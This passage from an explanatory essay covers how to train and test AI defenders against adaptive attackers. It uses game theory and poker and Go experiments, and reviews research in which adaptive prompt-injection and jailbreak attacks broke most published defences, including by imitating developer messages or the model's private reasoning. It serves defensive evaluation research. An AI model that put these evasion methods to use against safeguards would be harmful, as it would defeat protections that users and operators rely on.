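Because clones are least reliable in situations that people rarely reached, reinforcement learning can teach the defender to steer the game into those situations.

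Hu and colleagues saw signs of a similar problem in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. An agent can exploit a clone of human players in this game by finding odd moves that happen to make the clone play better but would confuse a person. The team trained an agent to score as highly as possible with such a clone. The clone averaged 19.7 points with a copy of itself and 23.2 with the agent. They thought 23.2 was high for such a weak partner and suspected overfitting. The agent averaged only 16.7 points with 56 human testers, although part of that drop came from playing with beginners. It averaged 21.2 in a separate experiment with experts.

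To discourage odd moves, Hu and colleagues anchored the responding agent to human play as well. Let Q(a) be the score the agent expects after action *a*, and let τ(a) be the probability that the clone gives to that action. The agent then takes:

the action a that maximises Q(a) + λ × log τ(a)

They set λ to 0.1. Suppose people choose one action 40% of the time and another 0.1% of the time. The natural logarithms of these probabilities differ by about 6, and multiplying by λ gives 0.6. The agent therefore takes the rare action only if it expects that action to earn at least 0.6 points more. A tiny advantage, which could easily come from an error in the clone, is no longer enough.

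The new agent also practised with a better model of human players and looked ahead during play. With the testers, it averaged 17.2 points to the first agent's 16.7, which is too close to show a difference. With experts, it averaged 22.2 points to the first agent's 21.2, and reached the maximum score in 32% of games, compared with 23% for the first agent. Each agent played just over 110 games with the experts, and neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.097 and p = 0.058). Hu and colleagues didn't test the three changes separately, so we don't know how much the anchor contributed.

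A defender in a competitive game could use an anchor in the same way, if there are records of how people responded to each kind of attack. For a language model, a natural anchor is the model before adversarial training. This should discourage strange replies that merely confuse the clone, but it would also slow learning if the defender needs to change a lot.

### Failures that the average score hides

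Testing a defender against a second clone, trained on different people's records, can show whether the defender exploits errors that only the first clone makes. But two clones trained in the same way may share many errors, and averaging results over ordinary games gives little weight to rare situations.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (2021), Knott, Carroll and colleagues borrowed a solution from software engineering, where programmers write unit tests to check that code gives the right result in a specific case. They wrote tests for agents that play the cooperative cooking game Overcooked, choosing situations where the right behaviour was obvious. In one, the agent has to move out of the way of a partner who is determined to deliver a soup. In another, the partner stops moving, so the agent has to take over the partner's work. Other tests leave unusual objects on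 the counters. The team varied the starting positions in each test because small, irrelevant changes could alter what an agent did.

None of the trained agents passed more than 65% of the tests. A hand-written planning program passed between 75% and 95%, depending on the kind of test, so the tests weren't unreasonably hard.

Knott and colleagues compared these results with each agent's average score with 20 unfamiliar partners. Half the partners were clones of people whose games the team had kept out of training, and half were hand-written models of human cooks. The two measures often gave conflicting results. For example, when the team started practice games from situations in recorded human games, the agents passed more unit tests, but their average score stayed the same if they had trained with clones and fell if they had trained with the hand-written models. The average score alone would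 have given the team no reason to keep this change.

Training with 20 clones instead of one improved both measures, even though the clones learned from the same records and differed only in their random starting points. Adding clones this way requires no new records, and it reduces what the agent can gain by exploiting one clone's errors. Using many of the hand-written models usually had no effect or made the results worse. Knott and colleagues suspect that those models were too different for the agent to learn to work with all of them.

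Similar tests for a language-model defender could include an attacker who changes the subject halfway through or an honest user who writes like an attacker. Some of the best ideas for tests will probably come from watching the defender. Knott and colleagues added tests after playing with their agents and deliberately behaving in ways that people rarely do.

### Adversaries and defenders that learned together

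A defender can also come to depend on the peculiarities of an adversary that learns alongside it. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) introduced an early test for this, called joint-policy correlation, in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. They repeated the same training run several times with different random seeds, and each run produced a pair of players. They then played every first player with every second player, including those from other runs.

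Let D be the average score of pairs that trained together and O the average score of pairs from different runs. The proportional loss from changing partners is:

loss = (D − O) / D

In a simple game of laser tag, where players scored a point for each tag, pairs that had trained together scored a combined 30.4 points. Pairs from different training runs, which differed only in their random seeds, scored 20.0, a loss of 34%. On two larger maps, the losses were 63% and 72%. In two games that needed little coordination, one about collecting apples and one about reaching a destination, the losses were only 0.3% and 2%.

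Lanctot and colleagues reduced the laser-tag losses to between 5% and 15% by training each player against a mixture of earlier policies. AlphaStar was trained against past opponents on the same principle.

A team can apply this test to attacks without recruiting anyone. It would do five training runs, then compare each defender's score against the adversary from its own run with its scores against the other four. It should use the defender's score alone, because adding both players' points, as the laser-tag figures do, hides which player got worse. A small drop in score wouldn't prove that the defender is safe, since all five adversaries may have learned from the same records and so lack the same tactics.

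### A best response to human habits

The defender can overfit to the recorded people's habits even if the clone is perfect and the defender has memorised nothing. Suppose people in recorded games of rock-paper-scissors throw rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20%. A defender that always throws paper earns 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30 points a round against them, while always throwing rock would lose 0.10 and always throwing scissors would lose 0.20. But the defender that always throws paper loses 1 point a round to an opponent who switches to scissors.

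The defender can reduce this risk by throwing paper a third of the time and choosing at random otherwise. Random play breaks even on average, so this mix cuts both the worst loss and the gain to a third. The defender now gains an average of 0.10 points a round against the recorded players and loses an average of at most 1/3 of a point a round against anyone else.

It can do better for the same risk by throwing rock a third of the time and paper two thirds of the time. Against the recorded players, this earns:

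2/3 × 0.30 − 1/3 × 0.10 = 0.167

An opponent who always throws scissors beats paper two thirds of the time and loses to rock a third of the time, for a net gain of 1/3. An opponent who always throws paper also gains 1/3. So the defender's worst loss hasn't changed, but it earns two thirds more. It earns more because it never throws scissors, the worst move against these players, which the simple mixture still throws in two rounds out of nine.

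### The restricted Nash response

Johanson and colleagues devised a way to find such policies in much larger games. They change the rules so that, in each game, the opponent must follow the model of recorded play with probability *p* and is otherwise free to do whatever hurts the defender most. The defender doesn't know which kind of opponent it is facing. Its equilibrium policy in this modified game is called the restricted Nash response.

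Take p = 0.75. If the defender always throws paper, the free opponent always throws scissors. Scissors then appear in 40% of rounds overall, because a quarter of the rounds are free and the model throws scissors in a fifth of the rest. Rock is now a better move than paper, so the defender should throw some rocks. If it throws too many, the free opponent switches to paper. The two pressures balance when the defender throws rock a third of the time and paper two thirds of the time. Other values of *p* give these results:

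| Value of p | Defender's policy | Earnings against recorded players | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | Each move a third of the time | 0 | 0 |
| Between 2/3 and 5/6 | Rock 1/3, paper 2/3 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| Above 5/6 | Always paper | 0.30 | 1 |

The first third of a point of risk increases earnings by 0.167, while the next two thirds add only 0.133.

Johanson and colleagues proved that no policy earns more against the model than the restricted response without also being more exploitable. A policy that earned more against the model and did no worse against the free opponent would score higher than the restricted response in the modified game. That is impossible because the restricted response is already the best policy there.

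### Poker programs against unfamiliar opponents

Johanson and colleagues tested the method in two-player limit Texas Hold'em, using existing poker programs as opponents. They typically recorded five million hands of a program's play, counted how often it took each action in each kind of situation, and used these frequencies as the model. They then computed a best response and a restricted Nash response to each model, using a simplified version of poker because the full game was too large. They chose *p* so that the restricted response had an exploitability of about 100 thousandths of a small bet per hand in the simplified game. By comparison, a player who folds every hand loses 750 thousandths.

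The table shows the winnings for four of the seven programs studied. "Others" is the average against the six remaining programs and a near-equilibrium program.

| Program studied | Best response against it | Best response against others | Restricted response against it | Restricted response against others | Near-equilibrium program against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −167 | 85 | 37 | 36 |
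| A60 | 2,170 | −472 | 582 | 7 | 93 |
| A80 | 1,048 | −318 | 293 | 11 | 41 |
| S1399 | 118 | −30 | 112 | 50 | 68 |

The best response to A60 won a huge amount from A60 and lost heavily to every other opponent. A60 was a very weak program, yet it beat every best response designed for another opponent. The restricted response to A60 won much less from A60 than the best response did, but still over six times as much as the near-equilibrium program. It roughly broke even against the other opponents.

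Small changes in the opponent also mattered. S1399 and S1239 came from the same method and differed only in how long the method had run. The best response to S1399 won 118 from S1399 and 75 from S1239, while the restricted response won 112 and 105. The restricted response apparently relied more on weaknesses that the two programs shared.

Johanson and colleagues then built two adaptive players, one using best responses and the other using restricted responses. Each player switched between its responses to four of the programs according to how well each response was doing. In 1,000-hand matches against two programs that had played no part in training, the player with restricted responses won more than the near-equilibrium program, while the one with best responses did poorly. This is encouraging for training on records, because the defender had learned to exploit weaknesses that the new opponents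 shared. However, the test used only two new opponents, and neither was designed to attack the defender.

### Trusting the records where there are more of them

The restricted Nash response uses one value of *p* for the whole game, although records usually cover some situations much better than others. *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* (Johanson and Bowling, 2009) tested the method against a version of Orange, a deliberately aggressive poker program. The best possible response in the paper's simplified game could win 28 thousandths of a bet per hand from Orange. With fewer than 100,000 recorded hands, raising *p* made the defender more exploitable and also reduced its winnings from Orange. The defender was exploiting errors in its model of Orange, which assumed that Orange would call in any situation missing from the records.

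The source of the records also mattered. A million hands of Orange playing itself were useless for computing restricted responses, because Orange avoided many situations that another opponent would force it into. Records of Orange playing a program that never folded, and called or raised at random, worked much better. Attack logs could have the same problem. If the recorded defender always refused in the same way, the log won't include attackers' replies to a defender that asks them a question.

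Johanson and Bowling's solution, the data-biased response, sets a separate probability for each situation. Let n(s) be the number of times the records show the opponent acting in situation *s*. One version makes the opponent follow the model there with probability:

c(s) = c_max × n(s) / (1 + n(s))

If c_max is 1, this gives 50% after one observation and 90% after nine. With no observations, the opponent is free to play any strategy, so the defender prepares for the worst case instead of relying on a guess.

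This version didn't overfit to the model of Orange, even with c_max at 1. Two others, which required ten observations before trust in the model reached c_max, didn't overfit either, but one that required only a single observation did. When Johanson and Bowling had only 100 or 1,000 recorded hands, one of the ten-observation methods won very little extra from Orange, but it added hardly any risk as long as c_max was below 1. It also produced useful policies from records of Orange playing itself.

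However, the data-biased response doesn't protect against opponents who change their habits in familiar situations. For example, rock-paper-scissors has only one situation. After ten recorded rounds with five rocks, three papers and two scissors, the formula with c_max = 1 gives a probability of 91%. That is above 5/6, so the defender always throws paper. c_max still has to allow for opponents who behave differently, because observations only show how people have behaved so far.

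A language-model version might use a clone of human attackers in situations with many records and a freely trained attacker in situations with few. It would be difficult to decide which situations are well covered, because almost no conversation occurs twice. A team would have to measure how similar two conversations are, and a poor measure could make a situation with few records seem well covered.

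### Checking the worst loss before playing

Neither method lets the designer set a limit on losses directly. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) adds a check that does. The agent starts with an equilibrium policy and watches its opponent. When it has good statistical evidence of a weakness, it computes a data-biased response to a cautious model of the opponent. It then calculates how much a perfect opponent could win against this response, and uses it only if that amount is within a fixed limit.

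The agent played 24 flawed opponents in Leduc hold'em, a six-card version of poker, with an exploitability budget of 0.15 chips a hand. By the end of 800-hand matches, it was earning 0.21 chips a hand more than equilibrium play, and its exploitability never exceeded the budget. An agent that used the same evidence but flipped a coin between equilibrium play and a full best response earned 0.23 more than equilibrium play, but its exploitability reached 2.04, nearly 14 times the budget. As in rock-paper-scissors, mixing a safe policy with a best response was an inefficient way to limit risk.

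The budget also protects against opponents who set traps. One test opponent played badly until the agent began to exploit it, then switched to the best response. The agent lost 0.009 chips a hand on average, compared with 1.25 for the same system without a budget.

Playing safely limits how much the agent can win. A player who knew each opponent's policy exactly could have earned 1.17 chips a hand, more than five times what the agent earned. Evidence also builds up slowly. If an opponent takes some action 28% of the time instead of the equilibrium 10%, confirming the difference takes about 1,000 observations, but 800 hands provide only tens for each kind of situation. Of 12 opponents with small weaknesses spread over many decisions, the agent found something to exploit in one after 800 hands and in seven after 5,000. Existing records could speed this up, but a log that combines many people's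 play describes the average player, who may differ from the current opponent.

Li and Huang can calculate the worst loss exactly because Leduc hold'em is small enough for a computer to examine completely. Nobody can do this for a language model, so a team has to train an attacker against the finished defender and measure the damage. The defender's worst loss is at least that large, but a better attacker might do more damage.

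Testing the defender against an equilibrium opponent doesn't measure its exploitability. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses paper breaks even against an equilibrium opponent, because that opponent never tries to punish the pattern. In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) trained a poker agent against a varied pool of weak opponents. They report that the agent exploited unfamiliar weak players and did no worse than before against equilibrium opponents. This result is useful, but it doesn't show how exploitable the agent is.

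### When exploiting known tactics is right

In rock-paper-scissors, whether the defender should exploit known habits depends on how many opponents depart from them. Suppose a fraction *q* of opponents choose whatever move hurts the defender most and the rest behave like the recorded players. Always throwing paper earns 0.30(1 − *q*) − *q* on average, and the rock-and-paper policy earns 0.167(1 − *q*) − 0.333*q*. Always throwing paper is best if *q* is below 1/6, the rock-and-paper policy is best between 1/6 and 1/3, and choosing at random is best above 1/3. These boundaries match those in the table for *p*, the share of opponents who follow the records, because *p* = 1 − *q*.

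The boundaries shift a lot if punishing opponents do more damage. If each point lost to them counts 100 times as much, always-paper is best only when they make up less than about 0.2% of opponents, and random play is best when they make up more than about 0.5%.

Exploiting known tactics therefore makes sense when opponents don't adapt, or when a rare loss does little damage. It suits a filter for mass-produced spam, because many senders use the same template on huge numbers of people, an occasional missed message does little harm, and the operator can retrain the filter when the templates change. It is a poor choice for an AI agent that can transfer money, because one successful attack could empty the account, and an attacker who can keep trying will look for tactics the defender never practised against. Old records are also a poor guide to *q* here, because attackers adapt.

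## Testing the defender on opponents outside the records

A team can use six kinds of test to see how its defender handles attacks that aren't in the records. The table lists them in roughly increasing order of difficulty.

| Test | Example | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded attacks | Emails from the log, rewritten | The defender hasn't simply memorised the wording |
| Held-out tactics | Attacks that frame the task as a simulation, with none of these in training | The defender can resist at least one tactic it never practised against |
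| Held-out people | Every attack by 50 contest entrants who are absent from training | The defender should resist similar people who attack in similar ways |
| Later dates | Attacks from the months after training | The defender has coped with changes in tactics so far |
| Trained adaptive attacker | A model that practises on this defender | That attacker couldn't win with the access and number of tries it had |
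| Live adaptive people | A prize competition against this defender | Those people couldn't win in the time they had |

The order is only rough. For example, when new people use old tactics, as they often do, a test on held-out people is easier than one on held-out tactics.

The first four tests need only recorded attacks, so they are easy to run and repeat. But recorded attacks can't adapt to the new defender, so it could pass all four tests and still fail quickly against a determined human attacker.

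One working attack proves that the defender can fail, while a pass shows only that a particular search found nothing. It therefore makes sense to run the cheap tests first and pay for a competition once the defender passes them. Every test also needs some harmless requests, to catch a defender that refuses everything.

If the defender fails on a held-out tactic and the team then trains it on that tactic, the tactic is no longer new to the defender, so the next test needs a different one.

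### How much a clean result proves

Suppose a team tries 300 independent attacks and none of them works. If the true success rate is *p*, the probability of this result is:

(1 − p)^300

At p = 1%, that probability is about 5%. If no attack succeeds, we can therefore rule out success rates above about 1% with 95% confidence. This upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of attacks.

If each attack has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who tries 100 times will succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. To bring the upper limit on the success rate down to 0.1%, the team would need about 3,000 attacks without a single success. Even at a 0.1% success rate, an attacker who tried 1,000 times would still have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

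The calculation also assumes that the attacks are independent, which recorded attacks rarely are. Suppose the 300 attacks consist of ten tactics, each in thirty wordings, and the defender either blocks a tactic in every wording or in none. The team has then run only ten separate tests, and the true rate could be as high as 26%.

The limit, like the Good–Turing estimate, applies only to attacks from the same source, so it doesn't cover an attacker who studies the defender and adapts.

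### Early evidence on transfer

The first studies of whether human adversarial data helps models handle unfamiliar inputs used questions that were hard but not malicious. Their models are long obsolete, but their experiments are unusually well controlled.

For *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (2021), Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues randomly divided 741 online workers into three groups, all of which wrote questions about short Wikipedia passages. Two groups earned a bonus for every question that a language model got wrong. The model was BERT for one group and ELECTRA for the other. The third group wrote questions without a model. The team compared training sets with the same number of questions about each passage, so any difference in the results came from how people had written the questions.

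A third model, RoBERTa, gave exactly the right answer 6 to 10 percentage points more often on three other adversarial tests after training on questions that had fooled BERT than after training on ordinary questions. But on nine of 12 datasets from other sources, BERT did significantly better after training on ordinary questions, by more than ten points on six of them. One of the exceptions was DROP, whose makers had also asked people to write questions that models got wrong.

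A likely reason is that people avoided whatever the model was good at. In samples of 1,130 questions each, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 50 of those that had fooled BERT. A model trained on the second set sees few examples of a common kind of question. Attack logs could be skewed in the same way, because red-teamers have no reason to keep using a tactic that one defender blocks, even if another defender is weak against it.

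Kaushik and colleagues also found that a random sample of the adversarial groups' questions, including failed attempts to fool the model, usually made better training data than the same number of questions that had all fooled it.

Their workers faced a model that never changed. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) tested whether repeatedly updating the model helps. (Wallace later co-led the work on GPT-Red.) Workers wrote statements about ten passages, and a model had to decide whether each statement followed from its passage. One group wrote without a model, another tried to fool a fixed model, and a third tried to fool a model that the team retrained after every round. Each group wrote 550 statements a round for 20 rounds.

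Experts wrote the test set of about 1,000 statements without a model to fool. For the first four rounds, the ordinary statements made the best training data. After 20 rounds, training on the statements aimed at the updated model gave the highest accuracy, 84.4%, compared with 93.2% for people. It also led to 26% fewer errors than training on the ordinary statements. Training on the statements aimed at the fixed model gave results between those two.

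The benefit probably came from repeatedly updating the model that workers were trying to fool. They fooled it less and less often, and their statements became more complex and more varied than those of the other groups. Training on the data also raised the accuracy of a different model, ALBERT, from 69.1% to 85.8%, compared with 83.1% after training on the ordinary statements.

However, the benefit of the adversarial data extended to held-out people but not to subject matter outside the ten passages. On two standard tests about other material, the models from all three groups did about as well as the model they had started from. A team that collects attacks on an email assistant, even over many rounds, shouldn't assume that training on them will protect a coding agent.

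GPT-Red is a successor to this approach that replaces the workers with a trained adversary. Both results support its basic design, in which the adversary always faces an up-to-date defender.

### When attackers change their methods

A defender that passes every test at release may still get worse with time. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet et al., 2025) studied this using ten months of dated conversations between real users and chatbots. Jailbreak detectors trained at one point in time did poorly against later jailbreaks. The jailbreaks changed gradually enough that retraining the detector every week on its own labels reduced the share it missed from 4% to 0.3%, with false alarms on 0.1% of harmless conversations.

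If the detector labels a new kind of jailbreak as harmless, retraining it on its own labels will reinforce the error. The team therefore added a separate monitor to look for unfamiliar jailbreaks.

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) studied how quickly a defender can recover after someone notices an attack. The best method used a language model to generate many variations on each observed jailbreak, then trained a filter on them. With one observed example of each strategy, the filter cut the success rate of similar jailbreaks by a factor of more than 240, and of less similar ones by a factor of more than 15. This result is a strong reason to collect records even if they can't prepare a defender for everything. But the method depends on someone noticing the first attack, and most of the successful attacks in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena gave the user no sign that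 anything was wrong.

Small changes in an opponent's behaviour can weaken a defender that never retrains. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents*, Wei, Bierbrauer and colleagues (2024) trained a defender on logs from a simulated military network where an insider was stealing data from a shared database. At first the defender mostly did better than a baseline that chose responses at random, but it got worse over later rounds as the insider's behaviour changed. The experiment was designed to keep the steps needed to steal the data the same and vary only the harmless commands that the insider mixed in.

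The defender had apparently learned to rely on such commands. For example, it would shut down the database server when someone ran a routine disk check on it, because the simulated insider had run the same check in the logs. The insider was a script, so the experiment is only weak evidence about people. But records of human intruders would also contain habits that have nothing to do with the attack.

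### Go programs and a known winning attack

Researchers can test adaptation in Go, where the winner of each game is clear. The best programs play far better than any human, but they are vulnerable to a "cyclic" attack. The opponent gets the program to build a ring of stones around a smaller group, then captures the whole ring while the program fails to detect the threat. A trained adversary discovered this attack, and people have since learned to use it.

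Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried three ways of fixing the weakness. They trained one program on positions that people had constructed to show the attack, trained another through repeated rounds against new adversaries, and built a third with a different kind of neural network. Some of these programs resisted the known attacks, but each lost most of its games to a new adversary that the team trained against it.

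Most of the reliable new attacks were variants of the cyclic attack. The programs had learned to handle the variants they had encountered, but not to avoid the general mistake. A test on reworded or slightly altered attacks might have shown this if it had included the right variants, but nobody knew which those were until the new adversaries found them.

Go should be a relatively easy case, because its rules never change and the defender starts out superhuman. Language models have neither advantage, since attackers can invent new kinds of message and the defender is often no better than a person at recognising a trick.

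### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of this kind for language models. It tested 12 published defences against attacks adapted to each one. For most of these defences, the originally reported attack success rates were near zero.

Each attack method repeatedly proposed attacks, scored the results, kept the best candidates and revised them. In the reinforcement learning version, a language model made five attempts per session and received the defender's response and a score after each one. The team ran 32 sessions for every test case. The model also received the section of the defence's paper that explained how the defence worked. In the search version, one model rewrote promising attacks while another rated them from 1 to 10, for up to 800 tries.

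| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | 95% or more |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 95% or more |
| RPO | Adds a protective instruction found by a search program | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains on examples of attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains on examples of attacks | 100% |
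| MetaSecAlign | Trains on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Use a separate model to detect attacks | 90% or more |
| PIGuard | Uses a separate model to detect attacks | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and looks for the same actions | 95% |

These rates are the share of test cases in which the attacker succeeded at least once. The twelfth defence, Data Sentinel, checks whether a piece of text can distract a model from repeating a secret word. The attacker got past it in every case and made the model do a different task from the one its user requested, with over 80% accuracy.

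Nasr and colleagues used different benchmarks for different defences, so the table can't be used to rank them. The results also depend on the model being protected. The figures for the four detectors come from tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the same detectors protected GPT-5 Mini, the search attack succeeded less often, in 49% of scenarios with PIGuard and 56% with Model Armor.

A fixed set of attacks can also make a vulnerable model appear to need no protection. The standard attack template from AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without any added defence. The search attack worked in 75% of scenarios, and in half of these it took no more than 58 tries.

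Knowing how a defence works helped attackers but wasn't essential. The search attack broke MELON in 76% of scenarios when the attacker wasn't told about the defence, and in 95% when the attacker had full knowledge of it. A determined attacker will probably have this knowledge if the defence is public.

### The defences trained on existing attacks

Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign are the most relevant to training against records, because their designers hoped that training on varied known attacks would protect a model from new ones. In 2024, human red-teamers broke RR, a defence that uses the Circuit Breakers method, on about half of their requests. Against the reinforcement learning attacker, a model trained with Circuit Breakers gave a harmful answer to every request in the test.

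In the StruQ test, the attacker had to make the model print a fixed phrase instead of doing its task. It succeeded every time, often by imitating the messages that a system's developer would write. The search attack succeeded against MetaSecAlign 96% of the time, whereas MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% success rate for AgentDojo's fixed attacks.

The training made MetaSecAlign, a modified version of Llama 3.3 70B, somewhat harder to break. The search attack typically needed 37 tries to succeed against it, compared with 14 against the original. The extra tries might discourage someone typing each attempt by hand, but they would barely slow down a program.

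Nasr and colleagues compare these results with earlier work on image recognition, where training on a fixed set of altered images also failed against attackers who adapted. Training helped there only when the attacks kept improving along with the defender, and even then only against the kinds of attack used in training. The self-play experiments with GPT-Red are consistent with this finding.

Developers trained all of these defenders on attacks produced by rules and search programs, not by a clone of human attackers, so the results don't show how a defender trained on human records would do. But they do show that a defender can stop nearly all known attacks and still fail almost completely against new ones, and there is no obvious reason why this would change if humans had written the known attacks.

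### The human competition

Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. It had 40 challenges based on AgentDojo scenarios, with ten models and five of the defences. Participants planted text in material that an agent would read, then watched the agent's reasoning and actions. They didn't know which model they were attacking or that it might have an added defence.

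The participants beat every challenge, although most of their submissions failed. For instance, only 0.2% to 0.3% of submissions against GPT-5 Mini worked when it was defended with Prompt Sandwiching. At a rate of 0.2%, 500 independent submissions have a 63% chance of including at least one success, so a crowd can break nearly every scenario even if almost all of its submissions fail.

Success rates per submission are a poor way to compare defences here. In 17 of the 30 pairings of a model with a defence, submissions succeeded more often with the defence than without it. On one task with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate was 9.3% without PromptGuard and 23.8% with it. The defence probably didn't help the attackers. Different people may have attempted the two versions, and some may have reused attacks from one version that had worked on the other. Shorter attacks also earned more points, so people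 who had already won often kept submitting variations.

The team could compare the participants with the search attack on 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search attack succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred of them attempted each scenario, while the search attack had only one run. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search attack.

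In late 2025, a good search program was about as effective as a skilled person, and a crowd was better than either. Attackers like GPT-Red have since become stronger, which may have changed how a program compares with an individual. A crowd still has the advantage that its members think differently from one another. Imitating that with a single program would require many runs with deliberate variety.

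### GPT-5.6 at three levels of difficulty

OpenAI used attacks from GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6, and Wallace and colleagues report how well the resulting model resists prompt injections. The results come from OpenAI, which built both models, but they cover several of the tests described above.

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|
| Human attacks from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, replayed | No genuine successes |
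| GPT-Red attacking adaptively in scenarios from the same contest | Success rate below 4% |
| Strong attacks, datasets and a whole domain held out of training | Defender resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks |

The replay produced one apparent success, which a person checked and found to be a grading error. This is evidence that GPT-5.6 can handle those particular attacks, but it is little evidence of what the same people would achieve if they attacked it today. The people in the contest wrote their attacks for older models and had no chance to adjust them. A fixed attack can fail on a model that is still easy to break, as AgentDojo's template did on GPT-5 Mini.

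GPT-Red could try its attacks on GPT-5.6 and revise them, so its success rate of under 4% is much better evidence. That rate is a large improvement on older models, since GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios. OpenAI describes the GPT-5.6 figure as an average across attempts, so a persistent attacker might do better.

GPT-Red is also not an independent test of GPT-5.6, because GPT-5.6 had trained on its attacks. GPT-Red had trained only against earlier defenders, up to GPT-5.5. An attacker trained against GPT-5.6 from the start might find weaknesses that GPT-Red misses, just as new adversaries found weaknesses in the repaired Go programs.

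The test on held-out attacks was the hardest of the three, even though the attacks couldn't adapt. For part of this test, Wallace and colleagues measured how often each of GPT-Red's attacks worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. They also held out one dataset from each domain, such as web search, and all tasks in which an agent writes and runs software. GPT-5.6 failed on 11% of attacks in the best case and almost half in the worst.

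Those failure rates show that training carried over only partly to stronger attacks and unfamiliar tasks. They don't predict how often the defender would fail in ordinary use, because the team chose some of the attacks for their strength. Grading errors also kept some scores below 100%. A defender can improve far more on a familiar tactic. When attacks imitated the model's private reasoning, which GPT-Red had learned to do during training, GPT-5.1 resisted only 5.2% of them and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%.

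None of the three results comes from people attacking GPT-5.6 live. A new competition would fill that gap, especially if entrants could use their own programs and knew how OpenAI had trained the model. A separate team could also train a new attacker against GPT-5.6, starting from another company's model so that it is less likely to miss the same attacks as GPT-Red.
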